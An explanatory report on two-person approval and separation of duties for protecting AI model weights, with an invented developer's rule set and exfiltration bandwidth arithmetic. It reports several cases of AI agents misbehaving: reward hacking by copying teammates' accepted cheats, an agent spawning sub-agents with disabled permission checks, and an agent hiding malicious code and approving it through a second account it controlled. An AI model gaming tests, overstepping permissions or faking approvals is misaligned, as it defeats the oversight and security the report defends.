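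Agents that work together can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In many experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

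| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most relevant to two-person approval. The reviewer was the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid offers two explanations: agents take acceptance as permission, and they learn a method that works from the record. Agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat, so keeping rejected work out of the shared record seems wise, though Vaid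 did not test this.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in companies. But they do show that ten agents reading the same record may act much less independently than ten employees would.

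### Where AI review is worth using

AI review has real advantages over human review, but most of them come with a related weakness.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed the change and 4.7 minutes when the same one did. | Fast approval also helps a thief, because colleagues have less time to notice. |
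| Coverage | An AI can read every change, including the small ones that people skip. | It may judge each change separately and miss what they add up to. |
| Fatigue | It does not get tired after a hundred requests. | If it has a blind spot, it may miss the same thing a hundred times. |
| Pressure | It has no bonus to lose and no family to threaten. | Anyone who can edit its instructions can change all its decisions at once. |
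| Strictness | It may object where a busy colleague would simply agree. | *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. |

These advantages matter most for frequent, low-risk work. Anthropic's 2025 report describes using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. One use is checking minor updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. Mistakes in this work are usually reversible, and people can spend the time saved on the sensitive files.

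When a request could lead to irreversible harm, such as the theft of model weights, an AI reviewer should be able to block it or send it to a specialist, but the AI's approval should not replace either of the two human approvals. The same applies to changes to the reviewer's own instructions, because an engineer who could edit them with only the AI's approval could persuade it to accept a weaker rule, then use that rule to get other requests approved.

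## What AI developers and security standards require for model weights

Some AI developers have said their staff cannot access model weights without a colleague's approval. Such a statement can be a commitment about what the company will do, a description of what it does now, or a claim that an outside auditor has tested. Almost all the public statements are descriptions by the companies themselves.

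### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its report on those safeguards, Anthropic describes what an employee must do to get access to model weights:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
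3. A second party authorises the request when the employee makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A thief who steals an employee's password cannot get past the first step without the key, and even with both still needs another person's approval. Because permissions expire, few people have access at any one time, so the security team has less activity to monitor.

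In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of future safeguards, which it called non-binding, that already included a hardware key, a reason for access, a colleague's approval and temporary access. The aim was to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The May 2025 report describes these safeguards as a working system.

The description omits details that determine how strong the control is: who may approve a request, whether the requester can choose the approver, how long the permission lasts, and whether it covers only one file and one destination. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the approver is independent of the requester.

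A separate control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief would need about 44 hours to send them out at 100 megabits per second, and about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The limit applies even if the thief has bypassed the approval system. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that it would very probably detect a theft before the thief could finish.

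### Insiders outside the standard

The ASL-3 security standard aims to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. Its scope excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

The standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits poorly with the two-party control, because an employee who can request access to the weights will normally meet the definition of a sophisticated insider. The control may still stop such an employee from stealing the weights, but Anthropic does not claim to meet its standard against them. Anthropic emphasises that the control protects against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

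According to Anthropic, its earlier policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revision on 14 May 2025 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it changed which employees the company had to defend against. In the same month, Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard and listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among its continuing work.

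Anthropic also had not finished "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and it wanted better figures on whether staff were resolving exceptions on time. It did not publish how many exceptions existed or whether any affected the weights. Even one account with a permanent exemption could let whoever controls it bypass the approval rule.

### The dispute over cloud providers

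Anthropic's models run partly on other companies' computers. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and staff at those companies maintain the machines.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to the post, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, which would include any such team at a company that hosts the weights. Because weights are no safer than the computers that hold them, a cloud provider's own team could probably get them.

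Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, commented on the post, but the post's author found the comment hard to interpret. In the discussion that followed, Anthropic's side replied that thousands of people at its partners did not have authorised access to the weights, and that leaving an attacker out of the standard did not mean Anthropic would dismiss a theft by that attacker.

The critic replied that authorisation did not matter, because the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider refers to access to the systems that process weights. A data centre technician may have access to those systems without permission to read the weights.

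Either reading of "access" causes a problem for Anthropic. If it means authorised access, few people at the cloud companies count as sophisticated insiders, so the standard requires Anthropic to be well protected against technicians and executives who lack authorisation. If it includes being able to reach the machines, the standard excludes those technicians and executives, and so offers no assurance against what may be a large group.

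Anthropic's two-party control does not stop a technician from removing a disk or reading a computer's memory, because neither act requires approval through Anthropic's system. Protection against this depends on the provider's own controls and on encryption. Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent safeguards, including protection against insiders, code review by several people and approval controls for deploying models, but the report includes no test of whether they do. Neither side of the dispute published how many people could reach the machines, so the public evidence does not show who was right.

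### How the policy changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced it with a third version, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards might take the lead.

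The two-party control now depends on several documents of different strength.

| What Anthropic has published | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although the details may change. | A voluntary commitment, which does not name the two-party control |
| A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. | A description in its risk reports |
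| It will keep to the practices it describes in those reports, or report noteworthy changes. | A voluntary commitment about the description |
| It aims to make most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. | A public goal |
| Developers of very powerful AI should be able to restrain any insider, including the chief executive. | A recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

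The first and third rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. Together, these provisions let Anthropic replace the two-party control with one it considers equally strong, provided it reports the change. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each safety level, which Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid". The flexibility is useful if a better control becomes available, but it leaves the company to judge whether the substitute is as good.

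Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable security controls, including the two-party control, which covers model weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic removed some details from the public version for safety reasons. It still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the scope of its protections, and said that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

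The next report appeared in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, the ten controls still included two-party approval. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the controls from the public version without saying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the approval rule has a known weakness. The standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could yet stop them or the most capable states.

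The same summary describes an incident in which two exceptions to normal safeguards, a missing log and disabled permission checks, made each other more serious. Anthropic did not log the AI use of one employee, who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which is the only reason Anthropic learned about the agents. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to check this against. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the bypass.

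Anthropic updated its public security goals in October 2026. It wants to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for signs of threats from human and AI insiders. The searches could reveal misuse by two people who approve each other's requests. The public version of the goals does not mention the two-party control by name.

### What outsiders have checked

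According to Anthropic's 2025 report, third parties examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and the company held general security certifications that required audits. Anthropic did not publish the auditors' findings on the two-party control, so the public cannot learn from these audits how often the control fails or how many people can bypass it.

Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk report on time without testing whether an engineer acting alone can copy the weights.

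A fuller review is required only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can also decide that the omissions are serious enough to require one, and the trust can request a review in other cases. The reviewer sees nearly everything and may publish criticism, but not confidential details.

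Anthropic also promises to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees. Some of them will know whether the description of the approval system is accurate, and the policy lets them report a breach anonymously. This check is useful, but it relies on employees to report their own employer.

The February risk report offers rare evidence of how carefully people review requests. Anthropic's coding agent usually needs the user's permission to run a command that was not approved in advance. Anthropic found that the users' review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly all the commands were harmless, so people stopped paying close attention. Most users also approved code changes automatically. Requests for model weights are much less frequent, so the result may not apply to them.

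### What other developers have published

OpenAI described a similar system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Access to the storage that holds its research model weights required approval from more than one party, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. Like Anthropic's, this account comes from the company itself.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level called "lockdown of unilateral access". At that level, nobody outside the core research team could obtain a model's raw weights by acting alone, except where the business needed it. The core team was exempt, although its researchers probably had the most opportunity to take the weights. In 2025, the company replaced its own levels with recommendations based on those of RAND, an American research institute. The framework was a plan for models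 that reached certain capabilities, so it did not show which controls were already working.

Meta and xAI gave less detail in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect the models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI wrote in its *Risk Management Framework* that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Neither framework described a rule that a second person must approve access to weights, though the companies may have one internally.

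### Approving a model's release

Approving access to a file is different from approving the next stage of a model's use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It bases its decisions partly on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

These reviews resemble authorisation in accounting. They determine whether a model may move to the next stage, but an engineer with direct access to the weights could still copy them without a review, so the company also needs a technical control on the file. That control can't replace the reviews, because two engineers can correctly approve a copy to the servers that staff use even though nobody has decided that the model is safe for staff.

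Anthropic requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, to approve each risk report and decide on any resulting plans for development or release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This adds approvers from outside management in cases where managers have the most reason to be lenient.

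Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions under it and receives reports of breaches. This combines authorisation with a duty close to reconciliation. Anthropic reduces the conflict by letting staff report breaches to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a member of the board.

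### RAND's five security levels

Companies' descriptions of their security are hard to compare because each company chooses which attackers to consider. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attack the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
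| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A normal operation by a leading state agency | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

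Insiders become an explicit concern at SL3, where RAND's examples of attackers include disgruntled employees. Two-person approval suits this level well. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker may be able to obtain both approvals, so a company also has to limit what two people could do together. RAND's general advice includes keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats.

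RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse. Both are meant to stop criminal groups, but ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet it and still be vulnerable to some of the insiders RAND considers at SL3.

In its advice to the industry, Anthropic suggests that developers will probably need security close to SL4 on RAND's scale once AI can do the work of a whole team of AI researchers. It thinks its own systems could plausibly reach that point as early as the beginning of 2027. Its main target date for strengthening security is July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by then. Anthropic could therefore have such a model before it has the security it recommends. Its policy does not forbid this, because the recommendation does not commit Anthropic to act alone.

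### The SL5 Standard

RAND's top security level, SL5, needs preparations that take years, such as new buildings and specially designed chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out which preparations developers would have to start early. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from AI companies, data centres and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

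The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and no law requires anyone to follow it. It adds instructions to NIST's catalogue, including the entry on dual authorization. Each developer first designates its "covered models", the ones powerful enough to need this protection. The developer then decides which actions need two people, focusing on those that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys that protect them.

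Any operation on the weights requires two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian from SenL-5, the highest of five levels of staff vetting. Checks for the lowest level are basic, while people at the top two levels and their references go through verified interviews. The draft leaves the full vetting rules to a separate document.

Requiring one of the two approvers to be a custodian reduces the number of pairs who could steal the weights together. If 50 people can take part in approvals and five of them are custodians, there are 1,225 possible pairs, but only the 235 that include a custodian can approve an operation on the weights. The drawback is that an attacker knows whom to recruit, and a corrupt custodian can work with any of the other 49 people.

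Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule with approval software or by splitting a key between people. They also apply it to the areas that house protected systems, where two authorised people must always be present. Only custodians may enter these areas without an escort. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest vetting level, needs a custodian to escort them, and the company must log what they do.

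Besides requiring approval, the standard keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must be in one building, and a physical limit on its outgoing data makes theft slow even if the other measures fail. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted disks. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and all software must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. These rules would block Ines's route to the weights through the nightly test script, unless the people who test and sign the code missed her extra line.

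The draft acknowledges that these restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow down its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly postponed the matching physical security.

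Staff vetting may be the weakest part of the standard. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough to resist a powerful state, or whether governments would have to help. They give this uncertainty as a reason for dual authorization. But if poor vetting lets a state place several agents in the same company, those agents could approve each other's requests.

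The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but it leaves measures specific to this threat for later versions. According to ai.rud.is, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access in July 2026, some without their normal safeguards. One agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. An approval system that counts accounts instead of people would accept this as two-party approval, which suggests that later versions of the draft will need to require approvals from different people.

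As well as the weights, the draft covers research and software that could help a rival build an equally capable model. This knowledge is harder to control with an approval rule, because a researcher who has legitimately learned a training method can remember it after leaving.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation. The law does not require two people to approve access. A company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

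A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by describing its controls vaguely. The law also allows companies to remove details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered the theft before anyone had used the weights might not have to report it under that provision.

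Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate documents, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than in its voluntary scaling policy. A promise in the policy, such as the two-party control, does not automatically become part of the framework that the law enforces.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The recommended measures include restricting access to the weights to people and software that need it, with multi-factor authentication and regular audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories may use other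 measures that achieve the same security goals, so they can use two-person approval to meet the code, but the code does not separately require it.

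## A worked rule set for copying and releasing model weights

This example takes the methods developed for payments and applies them to model weights. Larkspur is an invented AI developer, and its staff, rules and figures are invented too. It has about 400 employees and has trained one very large model. It keeps the weights in two data centres of its own and wants to offer the model through a cloud company.

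### Ten duties

Larkspur begins by listing the duties in a model's life. For each one it looks for permissions that are easy to overlook.

| Duty | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Store | Managing the encrypted files, disks and backups |
| Decrypt | Releasing the key, or changing which machines may receive it |
| Copy | Requesting, approving or making a duplicate, or restoring a backup |
| Export | Sending data or disks out of the company, or changing the rules for outbound network traffic |
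| Deploy | Starting a program that loads the weights, or editing the script that starts it |
| Evaluate | Testing the model and reporting the results |
| Approve release | Deciding whether the model may go to staff, to a partner or to the public |
| Publish | Signing and uploading the files, or making a storage folder public |
| Administer access | Creating accounts, granting permissions and choosing approvers |
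| Keep logs | Storing the records, deleting them or switching them off |

In accounting terms, storing, decrypting, copying and exporting are all forms of custody. The list has no entry for reconciling the records with what happened. Larkspur gives that work to internal audit, whose staff have none of the permissions in the table.

Ten duties form 45 pairs, many of them harmless. Some conflicts also occur within a single duty. For example, requesting and approving a copy both fall under copying, and creating accounts and granting them permissions both fall under "administer access".

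### Ten rules

| One person must not | Harm | Rule type | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a copy and approve it | Take the weights without anyone else's agreement | Per-item | The approval system recognises people by personnel number and rejects the requester's vote. |
| Read weights and change outbound network rules | Open a route out of the company and send the weights through it | Static | The access system refuses to grant the second permission. |
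| Hold storage access and release the decryption key | Take the encrypted file and unlock it | Static | Different teams run the storage and the key service. |
| Copy weights and alter logs | Take a copy and delete the record | Static | Every system sends its logs at once to a store that a separate team runs. |
| Approve copies and administer the approver group | Add a second account of one's own and supply both approvals | Static | Two existing approvers must agree to any change in the group. |
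| Create a service account and grant it weight access | Read the weights through an account that nobody else is watching | Per-item | The access system rejects a grant by anyone who created or controls the account. |
| Change a program that reads weights and approve the change | Hide an instruction that copies the weights | Per-item | The servers run only programs signed after another person's review. |
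| Carry a disk of weights and hold its key | Decrypt the disk on the way | Per-item | The key service sends the key to the receiving site after the disk arrives. |
| Evaluate a model and be its sole release approver | Overlook a bad result and release the model anyway | Per-item | The release system requires an approver who did not test that version. |
| Sign a release and publish it | Put an unapproved model online | Static | Different teams hold the signing key and the publishing account, and the publishing service rejects unsigned files. |

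The static rules cover combinations of permissions that would let one person finish or hide a theft before anyone could react. The per-item rules cover work that colleagues can safely do for one another. In every rule, "read weights" includes controlling a service account that can read them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Larkspur uses the same three, and several of its rules require different people to control them. An administrator who controlled all three could approve his own copy, release the key and delete the record.

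Each rule also needs an owner. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' public documents describe the systems that enforce access rules but do not identify who writes the rules. At Larkspur, the head of security owns the copying rules and the head of safety owns the release rules. Either can tighten a rule alone, but both must agree to relax one.

### Four members of staff

Larkspur scans its staff's effective permissions and starts with four people.

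| Person | Conflict | Remedy | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, a researcher who is on call for infrastructure one week in six | Reads weights and can change outbound network rules | On-call staff need a network engineer's agreement to open a connection. | 20 minutes in each of about six incidents a year |
| Rosa | Reads weights and can delete logs when a disk fills up | The logs go to the separate store as the systems write them. | None |
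| Viktor, a storage administrator | Manages the stored weights and can release the key | The security team takes over the key service. | 30 minutes for each of about 24 restored backups a year |
| Jonas, an access administrator | Approves copies and administers the approver group | He gives up approving copies. | Almost none |
| Jonas | Creates service accounts and grants them weight access | A second administrator makes the grant. | One working day for each of about ten accounts a year |
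| Hana, the head of evaluation | Tests models and is the only person who approves their release | A second approver, who took no part in the tests, must also agree. | Two working days for each of about six releases a year |

Rosa's first conflict is easy to miss because the roster software adds her to the on-call group when her week begins and removes her when it ends, without anyone filing a request that the access system could check. A scan on a random day has a one-in-six chance of finding the conflict, so Larkspur's scans treat everyone on the roster as always on call.

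Suspending Rosa's access to the weights during her on-call weeks would also resolve the conflict, but she would lose almost nine weeks of research a year. Narrowing the on-call role adds about two hours of waiting. She may still close any suspicious connection alone, except the one that carries the logs. OpenAI has used a similar restriction. Changes to its infrastructure needed approval from several people, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

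Viktor built both the storage system and the key service, so until now he could restore a backup alone in the middle of the night. After the change, the security team also needs someone on call. The team also has to change the key service's administrator password, because Viktor knows it.

Removing Jonas from the approvers leaves five. If each is available 80% of the time, the chance of finding two falls only from 99.8% to 99.3%. His other conflict needs investigation. According to the records, he created three service accounts last year and gave them all access to the weights. He probably did this because he was the only administrator on duty, but a colleague should find out who controls those accounts and whether they still need the access.

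Hana has no obvious way to steal anything, but she may trust her own tests too much, or her team may have promised a release date. She keeps her vote and can still block a release, but she can no longer approve one alone. OpenAI has a comparable step, in which it writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might fail. It draws on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and sometimes from outside experts.

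The second release approval takes more time than any other change, about 12 working days a year. Security also affects schedules at real developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new safeguards, including tighter security for research environments, as guiding the pace of the company's work.

### How much an approval allows

Larkspur's model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It stores each in two bytes, so the whole file takes up

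10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

A byte is eight bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit per second moves the file in

2 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

Suppose an approval simply gave Rosa access for eight hours. The connection could carry 3.6 terabytes in that time, or 1.8 copies. After making the copy she asked for, she would have about three and a half hours left, enough to send 80% of a second copy somewhere else. She could send the rest under her next approval.

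She could also shrink the second copy so it fits. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes quantization, which represents the weights with less precise numbers. At one byte per parameter, the file is only 1 terabyte and takes 2.2 hours to send. The shrunken model would usually perform slightly worse, but a thief might accept that.

A faster network makes the problem worse. At 10 gigabits per second, one copy takes 27 minutes, so someone could make 18 copies during an eight-hour approval.

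Larkspur's approvals therefore specify the file's hash, the destination and a maximum of 2.04 terabytes, which leaves 2% for data the network has to resend. They also keep a time limit.

### One request from start to finish

Rosa's team has free machines in Larkspur's second data centre and wants to study the model there.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Rosa requests one copy and gives the model version, the destination and her reason. The approval system adds the file's hash and size. |
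| 09:01 | The system picks two approvers at random from different departments, Samir and Grace, and hides each one's vote from the other. |
| 09:25 | Samir phones the team that runs the second data centre. They are expecting the file, so he approves. |
| 09:40 | Grace asks why a smaller model would not do. Rosa explains that the behaviour she is studying appears only in the large one, and Grace approves. |
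| 09:50 | The copying service calculates the hash again, verifies the identity of the receiving system and starts to send the encrypted file. |
| 14:17 | The copy finishes and the approval ends, whatever time remains on it. |
| 14:20 | The receiving system calculates the same hash. The key service now lets approved machines in the second data centre decrypt the file. |
| Next day | Internal audit matches the copy to the approval. |

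The whole process takes five hours and 20 minutes, including 50 minutes for the approval and checks before the transfer. The copying service sends the file, so Rosa never holds it. She studies the model through programs that another person has reviewed.

The rules must also cover interrupted transfers. If the connection breaks after 1.2 terabytes, starting over would exceed the 2.04-terabyte limit, so the copying service resumes where it stopped. Starting over requires a new approval. Otherwise, a thief could send most of the file to the right place, interrupt the transfer and ask to start again.

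Larkspur does not try to meet the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which would require a file this large to travel on an encrypted disk. It uses disks only when the network is too slow, and its rule about carrying a disk and holding the disk's key applies in those cases.

### Programs that read weights all day

Nobody could approve every use of the weights in this way. Suppose Larkspur serves its customers from 300 groups of machines, and each group reloads the model once a day. If two approvers each spent five minutes on every reload, they would need a total of 50 hours a day. Approving each step of training would be no easier. A job that saves its progress every three hours for 90 days produces 720 sets of weights, and a thief might want any of them.

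Larkspur approves the job instead of each read. The approval names one signed version of the program, the service account it runs under, the data centre, where it may save files, and a limit on outgoing data. The approval lasts 30 days, and any change to the program requires a new approval. No person may log in as the service account. An engineer who needs to investigate a crash uses a smaller model or requests access to the weights as Rosa did.

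The key service also has to check that it is giving the key to the right program. Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips to support remote attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement of what it is and what software it started with. The key service checks the signature before it sends anything. But they warn that current chips cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations to cause a leak. For example, a program allowed to read weights and write results might write the weights into the results, as Ines's script did.

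The last defence against this is a physical cap on outgoing data, which the draft standard would base on the size of the model. If Larkspur wants a theft of 2 terabytes to take at least 90 days, the cap has to be

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 megabits per second

Two megabits is about 250,000 characters of text. If each user receives 200 characters a second, which is a fast stream, the cap would allow about 1,250 users at once. That is plenty for Larkspur's own researchers but far too little for a popular public service. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief using that whole connection could copy the model in less than three hours.

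Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they ask for other controls where it is not. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Larkspur could also split its service across 100 separate sites with 10,000 users each. Each site would then need only 16 megabits per second, and stealing the weights from one would take more than 11 days. That is still much less than 90 days, so somebody also has to monitor the traffic.

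### Transfer, partner deployment and publication

Larkspur requires separate approvals for moving the weights to another building, letting a cloud company run them, and publishing them. These are different decisions, even though each involves copying the same file.

| Stage | Who must agree | Can Larkspur undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal transfer | Two copy approvers | Mostly. It can delete the copy and withdraw the key. |
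| Deployment at a cloud partner | Two copy approvers, two release approvers and a security reviewer who has examined the partner's site | Partly. It can stop sending the key, but it cannot prove that nobody at the partner kept a decrypted copy. |
| Open publication | Two release approvers, the chief executive and an outside expert, followed by a week's wait | No, once somebody has downloaded the files. |

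An approval for one stage never counts towards the next. Otherwise, an engineer could get approval to put the files in a partner's storage and then change the folder's settings so that anyone could download them.

For a partner deployment, the release approvers judge whether the model is safe enough for customers to use, and the security reviewer judges whether the partner's site is secure enough to hold it. OpenAI also reviews partner sites before deployment, because some advanced models may carry risks that make them unsuitable for certain environments. Larkspur's reviewer looks for several controls that Anthropic requires of its own partners, including audit logs, integrity checks and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

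Any single approver or engineer on duty can stop a release by halting the transfer or cutting off a partner's key. Restarting it requires full approval again. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined, somebody had the authority to extend a model's deployment, but nobody had matching authority to reduce it. They add that the companies may have such a person internally.

After the release approvers agree, the system records the hash of the files they approved. A security engineer, who cannot publish, signs that hash, and a member of the product team uploads the files. The publishing service rejects any files that do not match the signed hash, so the uploader cannot substitute another model.

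### The model that Microsoft could not take back

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to an employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The researchers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Android Authority reported that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure well.

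By then, several people had already downloaded and reposted the model, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The largest version has 141 billion parameters, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can download that in about 38 minutes, so a few hours were more than enough to copy it. One reposted copy was downloaded 9,808 times in a single month, according to *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

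Microsoft had a suitable policy, but apparently no technical control stopped the research team from publishing without the board's approval. Larkspur's publishing service would have rejected the files because nobody had signed them. The team would then have learned about the missing test before the release instead of after it.

The damage was probably small. WizardLM-2 was a modified version of Mixtral 8x22B, which anyone could already download, so withdrawing it would have kept little out of reach. A mistake with a far more capable model could do much more damage, and withdrawing that model would be no more effective. NTIA points out that developers cannot take back access to published weights, because people can keep sharing them privately after the original site removes them.

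NTIA notes that legal demands to remove a model may work better for large models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Few people could run Larkspur's trillion-parameter model at home, but a removal demand would not affect a foreign government with its own data centre. NTIA also describes staged release, in which a developer gives more people access over weeks or months so that problems can appear while few people have the model. Larkspur could first let outside researchers query the model, then let a few trusted ones study the weights on Larkspur's machines, before deciding whether to publish them.

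### Matching copies to approvals

Once the rules are in force, internal audit checks whether they work. It begins by matching every recorded copy against the approvals by hash, destination, size and time. In one quarter, the storage systems recorded 63 copies and the approval system 61 approvals.

| Result | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and approval match | 60 | |
| Approval without a copy | 1 | The requester no longer needed it. |
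| Copy without an approval | 3 | Two were backups made after the job's 30-day approval had expired. An engineer made the third with an emergency account during a power failure. |

All three unapproved copies have innocent explanations, but each exposes a fault. The backup program should have stopped when its approval expired. The emergency copy may have been justified, but the auditors still need to find out where it is and whether anyone has deleted it.

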